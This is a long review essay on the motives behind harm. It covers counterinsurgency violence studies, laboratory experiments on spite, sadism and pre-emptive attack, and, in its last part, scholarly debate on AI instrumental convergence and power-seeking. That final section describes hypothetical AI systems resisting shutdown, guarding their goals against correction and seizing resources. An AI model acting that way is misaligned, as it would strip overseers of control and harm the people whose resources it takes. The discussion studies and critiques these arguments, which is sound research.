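Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, notes that Kalyvas's review cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective punishment provoked more violence. But such cases are easy to misread. German troops occupying part of Russia in 1941 destroyed the village of Liakhovo with tanks after partisans attacked a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74 because existing bands split in half, as German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that the violence backfired. It is also hard to know what would have happened in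 Liakhovo if the Germans had not destroyed it, so researchers need to compare it with a similar village that the army left alone.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall found such villages in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base at Shali, where the gunners followed a doctrine called "harassment and interdiction". They fired at random times and for varying periods, without any sign of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for rebels. The other strikes came from the main Russian base at Khankala, mostly by accident or because soldiers were drunk. One Russian commander said his men "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells" and claim combat pay.

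Lyall matched each village the Russians shelled with one they had not, by population, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and several other characteristics. He compared the number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the matched villages. Attacks therefore fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages, or about 24 per cent of their earlier average.

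Lyall found no increase in attacks among neighbouring villages within five kilometres, which is evidence that the rebels had not moved their attacks there. Strikes that killed people were not followed by more attacks than strikes that killed nobody, although a theory based on revenge would predict that they would be.

He suggests that shelling divides villagers from rebels, because villagers see that the rebels can't protect them and may blame the rebels for attracting the shelling. In other wars, villagers have asked rebels to stop fighting nearby or have organised to keep them out. His explanation is plausible, but the study has counts of attacks and no direct evidence of what villagers thought or did.

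Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) raises doubts about whether the harassing fire was random. If the gunners secretly preferred certain villages, the comparison could be misleading. Lyall partly guards against this by matching villages on earlier attacks and Russian search operations, but he can't match them on things only the Russians knew.

If he is right, some of the harm helped Russia even though the soldiers who caused it weren't trying to help. A drunk gunner who fires for fun isn't using the villagers' deaths as a means to anything. But the shelling made rebel attacks less likely, so the harm wasn't gratuitous from the point of view of a government that wanted fewer attacks.

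Lyall estimates that the strikes prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 soldiers on the Russian side (plausible range 25 to 120). The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. A commander who cared only about his own soldiers would have had a reason to continue, though anyone who counted the villagers' lives equally would have stopped.

### Bombing in Vietnam and Iraq

American planners in Vietnam hoped that bombing would have a similar effect. Their aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used rounding in the targeting system to measure the effects. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Planners used the rounded score as one factor in choosing where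 to bomb. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was therefore more likely to be bombed than one that scored 3.51, although the two were almost equally secure.

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of these cut-offs and found that bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; on average, only 38 per cent of villages had one. The same increase in bombing made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active, and attacks on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely.

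The same increase in bombing also weakened the South Vietnamese government, making it 25 points less likely to collect taxes in a village and reducing access to primary school by 16 points. Bombing lowered a hamlet's security score in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. An air force that trusted the scores would have seen the hamlet becoming more dangerous and might not have suspected that its own bombs were the cause.

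In a 2011 study, Kalyvas, Matthew Kocher and Thomas Pepinsky had similarly found that bombing in September 1969 increased Viet Cong activity over the following months. To separate the effect of the bombs from the reasons for dropping them, they predicted each hamlet's bombing from its Viet Cong activity in July and August. Dell and Querubin object that this earlier activity probably affects later activity directly, not only through bombing. Their own comparison avoids this problem and covers a longer period, so it is better evidence, but the effect is in the same direction in both studies.

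In Iraq, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) studied civilian deaths caused by both sides between 2004 and 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area tended to increase soon after American-led forces killed civilians there, and to decrease after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro think civilians punish whichever side harms them by giving information to its opponent or withholding information from it. Reporting a roadside bomb takes little effort, so people can retaliate this way without fighting.

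But insurgents who killed civilians did not face this reaction in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and neither did the American-led forces in mixed areas. So a side may avoid the reaction when it kills people who have no other side to turn to, or who support it for other reasons. Dell and Querubin also mention an earlier study in which Condra and colleagues looked for effects over six weeks to six months and found that civilian deaths led to more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

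### Time, measures and alternatives

These findings differ partly because the studies cover different lengths of time. Lyall warns against extrapolating from his 90 days to the outcome of a war. In the region around Liakhovo, German repression held the partisans down until the autumn of 1943, when it became clear that Germany was losing. If shelling a village prevents half an attack in the first three months, but children who grow up angry add a tenth of an attack in each of ten later quarters, the shelling causes half an attack more than it prevents. A researcher who studied only the first three months would count it as a success.

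The studies also measured different things. A fall in attacks can mean that rebels are weaker, or that they already run the village and have nobody left there to fight. Dell and Querubin had information on guerrilla squads, taxes and schools as well as attacks, which makes it easier to tell these two explanations apart. Lyall argues that the decline in Chechnya showed weakness, because custom pushed the rebels to avenge injuries quickly, so they would have attacked if they could.

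The people under fire also had different alternatives. By 2005 only 500 to 750 active rebels remained in Chechnya, where Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers a few years earlier, so the rebels could hardly have sheltered everyone who feared the shelling. The Viet Cong, by contrast, had fighters in many villages and a political organisation ready to receive recruits. This is the difference we would expect from Kalyvas's theory, though two wars can't prove that it explains the results.

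Suppose an army that cares only about winning would gain 5 by shelling a village if the rebels are too weak to protect anyone, and would lose 10 if they aren't. It should shell only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rebels are weak. If it can find out by waiting a month, it should usually wait, because shelling can't be undone and the army can still do it later.

An army should also compare shelling with its other options. Lyall notes that Russia never tried to win the villagers over, so nobody knows whether that would have prevented more attacks than shelling did. Siroky and Dzutsati report that scholars and strategists generally think selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence. In Vietnam, the US Marines put soldiers into villages and ran development programmes, while the US Army in the neighbouring region relied on firepower. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets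 near the boundary and found that those on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and thought better of the Americans. The Marines and the Army may have differed in other ways, but even if bombing works better than doing nothing, an army that relies on it could still lose the war as a result.

All this evidence concerns armies that leave most of their victims alive and then have to deal with them. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, count about fifty episodes of large-scale killing and forced displacement of civilians since the Second World War, and report that most were carefully planned and independent of military goals. A group that wants a larger share of a country's oil or land can gain from having fewer people to share it with, and if it kills or expels nearly all of the others, few will be left nearby to join a rebellion.

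## Laboratory experiments on spite, sadism and pre-emptive attack since 2001

It is hard to tell why people do harm in a war. A gunner who shelled a Chechen village may have been obeying orders, drunk, frightened or enjoying himself, and the damage was the same in each case. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the usual reasons for doing harm one at a time and see who still does it. Economists have mostly done this by letting volunteers destroy each other's money.

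### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let players give up some of their own cash to "burn" other players' money. According to Reason (2002), players in groups of four started with nearly equal sums and gambled on a computer, and everyone knew that two of the four received extra cash. Burning was anonymous. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62 per cent of players burned some of the other players' money.

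Zizzo and Oswald also varied the price of burning. The price elasticity of burning was mostly below one, so when the price rose by 10 per cent, players cut their burning by less than 10 per cent and spent more on it in total. Someone indifferent to other people's losses would have paid nothing.

But these players may have had a further purpose. Two people in each group had received money they hadn't earned, and burning it brought their totals closer to everyone else's. A player who burned money for that reason was using the harm as a means to a fairer result or a better place in the ranking. Zizzo's related experiment, *Fear the evil eye*, supports this reading. Almost half of the players burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings, and roughly three in four seemed to favour a more equal ranking.

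Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, tried to remove every such purpose. Two players each received a sum of money and repeatedly decided, at the same time, how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying money brought no gain and didn't reduce inequality. In one version the computer also destroyed money at random, so a player who lost some couldn't tell whether the other player was to blame. In this version, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions. When they could see who had done what, destruction soon became rare. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes Abbink and Sadrieh's explanation that players were afraid of retaliation.

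This is what the theory of repeated dealings predicts for harm that brings no gain. The result also suggests that many players who behaved well in the open version would have behaved worse if they could have hidden it. The 40 per cent may exaggerate how many people are spiteful, though. It is a share of decisions, so a few very spiteful players could account for much of it. Some players who lost money to the computer may also have suspected the other player and retaliated.

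*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) describes a game in which two players received the same amount of money and could pay to reduce each other's. They played only once, so neither could take revenge. In one version there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway, and significantly more people paid to destroy it. This is odd if they simply wanted the other player to lose money, because the same payment then causes a smaller loss on average. For example, if chance wipes out the money one time in three whatever anyone does, paying to destroy 60 causes an average loss of only 40.

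Abbink and Herrmann's explanation is that destroying money feels less wrong when it might have vanished anyway. If so, some players in the other version wanted to destroy money but held back because it felt wrong, and a fairly small excuse was enough to overcome that reluctance. Hume doubted that anyone would tread on a stranger's gouty toes without a reason, but the walker he imagined would have had to admit, at least to himself, that he had done it.

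Economists have run many versions of these games. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which presents two meta-analyses of them, describes the research as smaller and more varied than research on generosity, so the rate of destruction in one version may not be the rate for people in general.

### People who enjoy hurting others

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, used questionnaires with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" to find people who say they like causing pain. They then asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs received three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden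 barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill and another 27 per cent to help. A sadism score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill. This estimate adjusts for gender, fear of bugs and three other antisocial traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others). It is imprecise, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers left out gender and fear of bugs.

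The experimenters made every job unpleasant because most people would have picked a pleasant one. A student may therefore have chosen a bug-killing job just to avoid cleaning toilets, so the 27 per cent doesn't measure how many people like killing. The students' reports of how they felt are more informative. Among students with high sadism scores, those who took a bug-killing job reported much more pleasure than those who didn't, while among students with low scores the choice of job made no difference.

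In the second study, another 71 students played a computer game against an imaginary opponent. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the loser with noise. The opponent always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. When students could blast the opponent without doing any extra work, those who scored high on sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Other students had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense. The correlation between these students' scores and how often they did this work was 0.40 for sadism and 0.22 for psychopathy.

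Making people do a boring task before they can hurt someone is a good way to tell malice from indifference. Someone who doesn't mind hurting people may do it when it takes no effort, but only someone who gets something out of it will work for the chance. But the evidence that sadists differ from psychopaths in this way is weak. Only 39 students were in the group that had to work, and when Buckels and colleagues compared all the traits together, the effect of sadism just missed statistical significance (p = 0.08).

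*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. Some participants chose how loud a noise to play into another person's headphones, and others chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, whether or not the other person had provoked them, and enjoyed the aggression more.

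In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, David Chester describes a test of what these people were enjoying. The researchers told half of the participants in one study that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed themselves more than others if they thought the victim had suffered, and less than others if they thought the victim hadn't. A harmless substitute would therefore have satisfied them only if they believed it had hurt someone. Nietzsche could still say that they were enjoying their own power.

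Sadistic participants also felt sadder and angrier soon afterwards. This might give a cruel person a reason for restraint that applies even when nobody can retaliate. Suppose an act of cruelty brings him 5 units of pleasure and then 7 of misery. If he cares only about how he feels, he should refrain. But if he also values the victim's suffering for its own sake, at 10 units, as Caligula might, he should go ahead. Chester suggests that sadists may respond to the bad mood by looking for another victim.

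Other studies have found that sadists feel better after violence, so a cruel person won't necessarily regret it. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, people with higher sadism scores were in a better mood after playing a violent game. But they were also in a better mood after a non-violent one, and a game has no real victim. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, cites an experiment in which the mood of people told to start by grinding up five bugs changed more favourably than that of people told to start with one.

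*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) supports the distinction between wanting harm and not caring about it. It measured participants' "affective sadism" and asked how they would feel about various harms and whether they would be willing to inflict them. People with more affective sadism were more willing to cause emotional harm, even when the researchers controlled for differences in empathy. However, these participants only had to state their willingness, whereas the students in the noise game had to do the work of counting letters.

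### Striking first

Hobbes argued that people who only want to be safe may attack because they fear that others will. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested this with a game. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. If neither did, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other 1,000 yen, and disabled the other's button.

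Greed can't explain pressing the button, because a player who presses it always ends up with less money than if both had waited. Spite can explain it, since the attacker finishes with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. Fear of being attacked can too. To separate the two, the researchers ran another version in which only one player had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear. About half of the players attacked in the ordinary version, but only one of 26 did when the other side couldn't strike back. With so few players, the true rate could be as high as about one in five, but fear clearly explains most of the difference.

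How much suspicion justifies an attack? Suppose a player is sure of being quicker than the other, and puts the chance of an attack at *q*. Waiting costs an expected 1,000*q* yen and attacking costs 100, so a player who wants only to keep as much money as possible should attack when *q* is above

100 / 1,000 = 10 per cent.

About half of the players attacked, so the suspicious ones were right to be worried. The suspicious players also posed a threat to the others.

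In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students. Each started with 1,000 yen (about nine dollars) and lost 500 if attacked, which raised the threshold to 20 per cent. This time 19.3 per cent attacked. A student who knew that figure would have expected to lose 96.5 yen by waiting, slightly less than the 100 yen it cost to attack. Men attacked much more often than women (30 per cent against 5). The researchers had not expected this difference and could only speculate about its cause.

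Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would be happier with a successful attack or with both sides holding back. Of the 34 who had attacked, 17 preferred that both hold back, 12 said they would be equally satisfied either way, and five preferred the successful attack. The researchers count only those five as spiteful. But the 12 were equally satisfied even though attacking left them 100 yen poorer. They may not have cared about 100 yen, or beating the other player may have made up for the loss, so spite could have played a part in more attacks than the researchers suggest.

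The researchers had also grouped the students by whether they liked paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as they attacked outsiders. Real social divisions may not matter much in this game either. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* used a new version with 1,153 Japanese participants, some facing a Japanese opponent and others an immigrant, and reported no significant difference between the two groups.

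Two other findings are harder to explain by fear. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that attacks were most common when a group of three faced one person, although they had expected people to attack most often when facing a group. They suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected the lone person to strike first out of fear. If so, strength may not calm an agent down, because the strong may attack the weak in anticipation of a frightened attack. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, describes a group version in which a threat made people feel intense fear, but also hope, and didn't change how often they struck first.

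### When the other side might catch up

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two players earned money over many rounds and had time to build up trust. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far and most future ones and couldn't strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found that players strongly feared an attack made out of pure nastiness, although they found no such nastiness. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led as many as 80 per cent of players to strike.

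Abbink, Dong and Huang then let 228 students buy weapons. In each of 12 rounds, a player could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket", and the player with more rockets could pay 1.50 to deactivate the other. If they had equal numbers, a strike deactivated both. Striking earned nothing directly, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of others would never have struck or bought a rocket.

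When players could see each other's rockets, a strike occurred in 13 of 29 pairs. One player gained a lead in 17 of the pairs, and nine of those leaders struck immediately. When the researchers hid the rockets, only three of 29 pairs ended in a strike. When they gave one player half a rocket at the start, so that the two could never be equal, 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike.

A leader in this game is safe for the moment, but the other player may overtake him. Most of the strikes in the unequal pairs happened when the players were only half a rocket apart. Of the nine unequal pairs that stayed at peace, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player that far ahead could watch the other buy a rocket and still have time to respond. This suggests that a secure lead makes people less violent than a narrow one does. But the researchers didn't assign the wider gaps at random, and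 peaceful players may just have been more likely to reach them.

A leader might also strike to save money, rather than out of fear. If he expects his rival to keep buying rockets for ten more rounds, staying ahead will cost him $10, while a strike costs $1.50. Three other players struck in the last round, when they were ahead and had no later rounds to worry about. Enjoyment seems the most likely motive, though none of them said afterwards that they had enjoyed it.

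Trade worked better than weapons at preventing strikes. When unequal pairs could also bargain over seven dollars in each round, strikes fell from 70 per cent of pairs to 27 per cent. A striker now lost a trading partner, the same reason Diodotus gave for not ruining cities that paid tribute.

An agent may also attack a rival that has no power to attack it. In Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, a declining player and a rising one share a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. Only the declining player can start a war, so it has no attack to fear. If it fights now, it has a probability *P* of winning both prizes and pays a cost *C*, so fighting is worth 2*P* − *C*. The rising player can offer at most the whole of the first prize, because nobody will believe a promise about the second one after it has become stronger. The declining player therefore does better to fight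 whenever

2*P* − *C* > 1.

If its chance of winning is 80 per cent and war costs 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3 and no offer can prevent war. If war costs 0.7, fighting is worth only 0.9 and a generous offer can prevent it. The students who played this game followed the theory only loosely. They fought less often when they could send each other messages or when they met the same partner repeatedly. They almost never fought when war was costly and the rising player's first offer was large enough.

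### Attackers with something to gain

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues separate greed from fear by assigning them to different players. An attacker and a defender each start with 10 units of money and secretly decide how much to spend on the fight. If the attacker spends more, he takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise each keeps what he didn't spend. The defender can't take anything, so he spends only to protect himself. The attacker is in no danger, so he must be spending out of greed, spite or a wish to win.

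An attacker who expects the defender to spend 4 can spend 5 and take 6. If he expects the defender to spend 5, he must spend 6 to take 5, so a greedy attacker does not attack and only a spiteful or competitive one does. In De Dreu's experiments, defenders generally spend more than attackers, but many attackers still attack. Reddmann (2024), a doctoral thesis that De Dreu supervised, reports two experiments in which transfers of resources reduced conflict without eliminating it.

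Only one in 26 players paid 100 yen to attack someone who couldn't strike back, when attacking earned them nothing. De Dreu's attackers couldn't be attacked either, but they could profit from attacking. Most people, it seems, will leave others alone even without fearing them, as long as they don't give up money by doing so.

The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, under instructions that avoided words like "attack". The victims lost money that the researchers had just given them, and researchers can't ethically allow much worse harm. Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. People might have far stronger scruples about killing someone than about costing him five dollars. But if attacking means losing 100 and being attacked first means losing 100,000, there is reason to strike first once the chance of being attacked exceeds one in a thousand, and few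 rulers are confident that the risk from their rivals is lower than that.

### When one act has several motives

Psychologists used to divide aggression into a hostile kind, which is angry, impulsive and aimed at hurting someone, and an instrumental kind, which is planned and aimed at some other goal. In 2001 Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued for giving up this division. They pointed out that angry people can plan their revenge for months and that a single act often has both kinds of motive. A man who beats up someone who insulted him may want to hurt him, restore his own reputation and discourage further insults.

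We can't tell which motive came first from the pleasure someone feels in harming another, either. *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* (Quansah and Gagnon, 2023) notes that a soldier may feel elated after shooting to kill for his country, and that hurting someone can feel good even to very non-violent people. The soldier might have fired just as readily if he had expected to feel sick.

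This objection affects the distinction between instrumental, terminal and by-product harm less than it affects the older one, because an angry harm can be instrumental and a calm one terminal. By definition, by-product harm can't overlap with the other two. But the same death can be both instrumental and terminal. Suppose a massacre is worth 20 to a council because it prevents revolts, and another 5 because the council hates the town. What would stop the council depends on what the massacre costs:

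| Cost of the massacre | Worth doing for security alone (20)? | Worth doing for hatred alone (5)? | Worth doing for both (25)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 22 | No | No | Yes |

At a cost of 22, the council carries out the massacre only because it has both motives. Removing either would save the town, so it makes no sense to ask which is the real one. At a cost of 10, convincing the council that the massacre would prevent no revolts is enough to save the town. At a cost of 3, the council would carry out the massacre out of hatred alone.

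The test of offering a harmless alternative also needs more care. This council would refuse a garrison that cost the same and worked equally well, which shows that it wants the deaths for their own sake. But at a cost of 10, it would not have killed anyone if it hadn't also been worried about revolts.

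## Harm as a by-product of optimisation: the argument about machines since 2008

The council in the last example had two reasons to want the townspeople dead. Most worry about artificial intelligence concerns an agent with neither reason. It has no use for people's suffering and takes no pleasure in it, but causes it while pursuing something else. The garrison that ate a town's grain did the same, but human beings usually care at least slightly about one another and want only a limited amount of grain. Since 2008, writers on AI have asked what a far more capable agent would do if it lacked both limits.

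The computer scientist Steve Omohundro began the discussion with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any advanced AI system would try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He compared the tendencies to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people with very different aims do so because failing to file would cause trouble that interferes with those aims.

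### Any goal, and the same few means

Bostrom's argument has two parts. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a particular beach as its only final goal.

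Hume's view that reason can't tell us what to want would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't need it. Even if a value-based theory is true, and a fully rational agent would see that Caligula ought to stop, a machine might plan superbly without being able to see this. Bostrom says that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational without being stupid. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals real machines will have, although Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one with anything like human values.

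The second part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. A machine whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers, and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them under the same conditions. Bostrom's list of such means is close to Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

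Even a machine with a modest goal might not stop once it seems to have achieved it. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine keeps checking, and acquiring the resources to check with, as long as nothing else would serve its goal better. Similarly, a machine whose goal concerned only one planet could use the rest of the galaxy to defend that planet.

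### Why indifference is enough

In an invented example, each unit of land that a machine takes adds 0.01 to its goal and costs the people living there 50. If their losses have a weight of *w* in the goal, taking the unit is worth

0.01 − 50*w*.

When *w* is zero, the machine takes the unit, and then every other unit it can reach. Any weight above 0.0002 stops it. That is very little concern, since an agent with a weight just above 0.0002 would still impose a loss of nearly 5,000 on other people to gain 1 for itself. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point this way: "The issue is not malice, but indifference."

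A small weight may later stop being enough. If better technology makes each unit of land worth 1 to the machine, the threshold rises from 0.0002 to 0.02. A machine with a weight of 0.001 that had spared people for years would then start taking their land, although it cared about them as much as before.

A machine's reason to avoid harm depends heavily on whether its goal has a limit. Suppose 400 of 1,000 units of land are empty. A machine that needs only 300 will take empty ones if removing inhabitants is even slightly troublesome. A machine that can always use more will take the 400 empty units and then the 600 inhabited ones. Giving this second machine a harmless way to get land protects nobody, because it will use the harmful way as well.

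Bostrom's account of the danger mixes instrumental harm with by-product harm. He says that human beings might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources. A machine that kills people because they could switch it off is doing instrumental harm, for the same reason as Hobbes's frightened neighbours. One that covers their fields with solar panels is doing by-product harm, because its goal would be served equally well if they moved elsewhere. Yudkowsky's best-known remark on the subject, that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", describes a case near the boundary. The death itself does nothing for the machine's goal, but the machine can't take the atoms without killing the person.

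### Goals that leave something out

The worry is that people will try to write down what they care about as a goal for a powerful machine and leave something out by accident. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who cares about several things, all of which compete for limited resources, and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. They identified the conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete goal for long enough pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

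A simple case shows the mechanism, though with a milder outcome. A farmer's welfare is the square root of the resources that go into crops plus the square root of those left in the river. Of 100 units, 25 are in crops, 49 are in the river and 26 are idle, so his welfare is 5 + 7 = 12. He tells a machine to maximise crops and forgets to mention the river. The machine first puts the idle resources into crops, which raises his welfare to about 14.1. It then drains the river until crops have all 100 units, and his welfare falls to 10.

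At first the farmer has good reason to be pleased. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can do better if they can revise the goal over time, so this farmer would benefit from changing the machine's goal once the idle land had run out. But if Bostrom is right, a capable machine has a reason to stop him, because a machine with a revised goal would grow fewer crops.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that future machines would take instructions as literally as the one in Stuart Russell's story, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. (The tumours are instrumental harm, since the trials need them, but the same disregard for people explains them.) Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible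 moral reasons. He thinks systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing understand that a cure doesn't justify every harm.

Machines probably do understand what people object to, but the orthogonality thesis allows them to understand it without caring. A sensible answer to a question is also only weak evidence of what a machine would do if it had laboratories and a deadline. Researchers have since run a better test by putting real systems in situations where harm would serve their goals.

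### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put convergence on a mathematical footing. Thorstad gives a simplified version. An agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. It discounts the future by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts for *γ* times as much. The power it has in state *s* is

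Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which is subtracted because power concerns what happens next. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total over time into something like an average per step. Power in this sense is how well the agent can do, on average, across the goals it might have.

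Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle permanently in room A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned at random to these four outcomes, and each of the 24 possible assignments represents a different goal. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so the agent does better by going through the door in the other 18. The power of being shut down is the average reward there, 2.5. The power of standing in the doorway is the average of the highest reward among the three rooms, which is (18 × 4 + 6 × 3)/24 = 3.75.

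Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that a first act leads to a region that offers, after relabelling the states, every future that a second act's region offers, and that no other act leads to either region. Then, however patient the agent is, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first act as favour the second. Since shutdown leaves only one future, agents of this sort tend to avoid it. They also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of anyone else around, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

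Thorstad thinks the problem is that the theorem does not establish the conjecture. An agent can keep its options open without ruling the world, and it might do so in order to help people.

He also turns the theorem against itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 resting places and there are still three rooms behind the door, the best of the 15 rewards lies in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents will now enter Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, we have an easy way to make machines safe. But if any sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and not be drawn in by their number, then counting states was a poor guide to what agents do.

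The second answer seems right, and it leads to Thorstad's main objection. Most reshufflings of an agent's goal may favour avoiding shutdown, but the agent acts on its own goal, and the theorem gives no reason to think the reshuffled ones are likely. Thorstad would sooner help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he might commit against her doesn't make him more dangerous. For machines, much then depends on how reliably training picks out good goals from the many bad ones. Thorstad is fairly confident that a superintelligent machine would learn at least that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but people who find the theorem worrying tend to be unsure of this.

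### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Other philosophers have objected that a machine won't necessarily seek resources just because they would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. A superintelligence whose goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own intelligence or take the atoms in your body, since doing so would only delay the delivery.

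Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. Between any two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, she is biased towards acts whose results are more certain, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices. If a different prize is on offer every day and taking one ends the game, she will probably wait on the first day, because only one of the many prizes is available that day.

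He doesn't think that these biases amount to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either leave a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so all else being equal, the bias favours pulling the trigger. A real bias can also make little difference. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either.

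But Sia is an odd stand-in for the machine that people fear. Because her desires are random, she is almost never exactly indifferent between two outcomes, and she is as likely to prefer the one in which a town survives as the one in which it doesn't. The machine that calculates pi is indifferent to everything else because its goal is narrow. So the case for by-product harm depends on designers producing narrow goals, or on training producing them by accident. Gallow's results don't show how often that will happen, and he would agree that we have to find out by studying real systems.

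Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. In one example, Brett will achieve almost any goal better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this isn't alarming, because he can eat soup instead. Similarly, nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to seek enormous resources rather than none. We should be alarmed only if the machine has a reason to seek enormous resources rather than moderate ones, and many goals don't provide one. A person who wants a stick of gum can buy it with one dollar as surely as with a million. Comparing a massacre only with a pardon is the same mistake, when twenty executions would have made the city just as secure.

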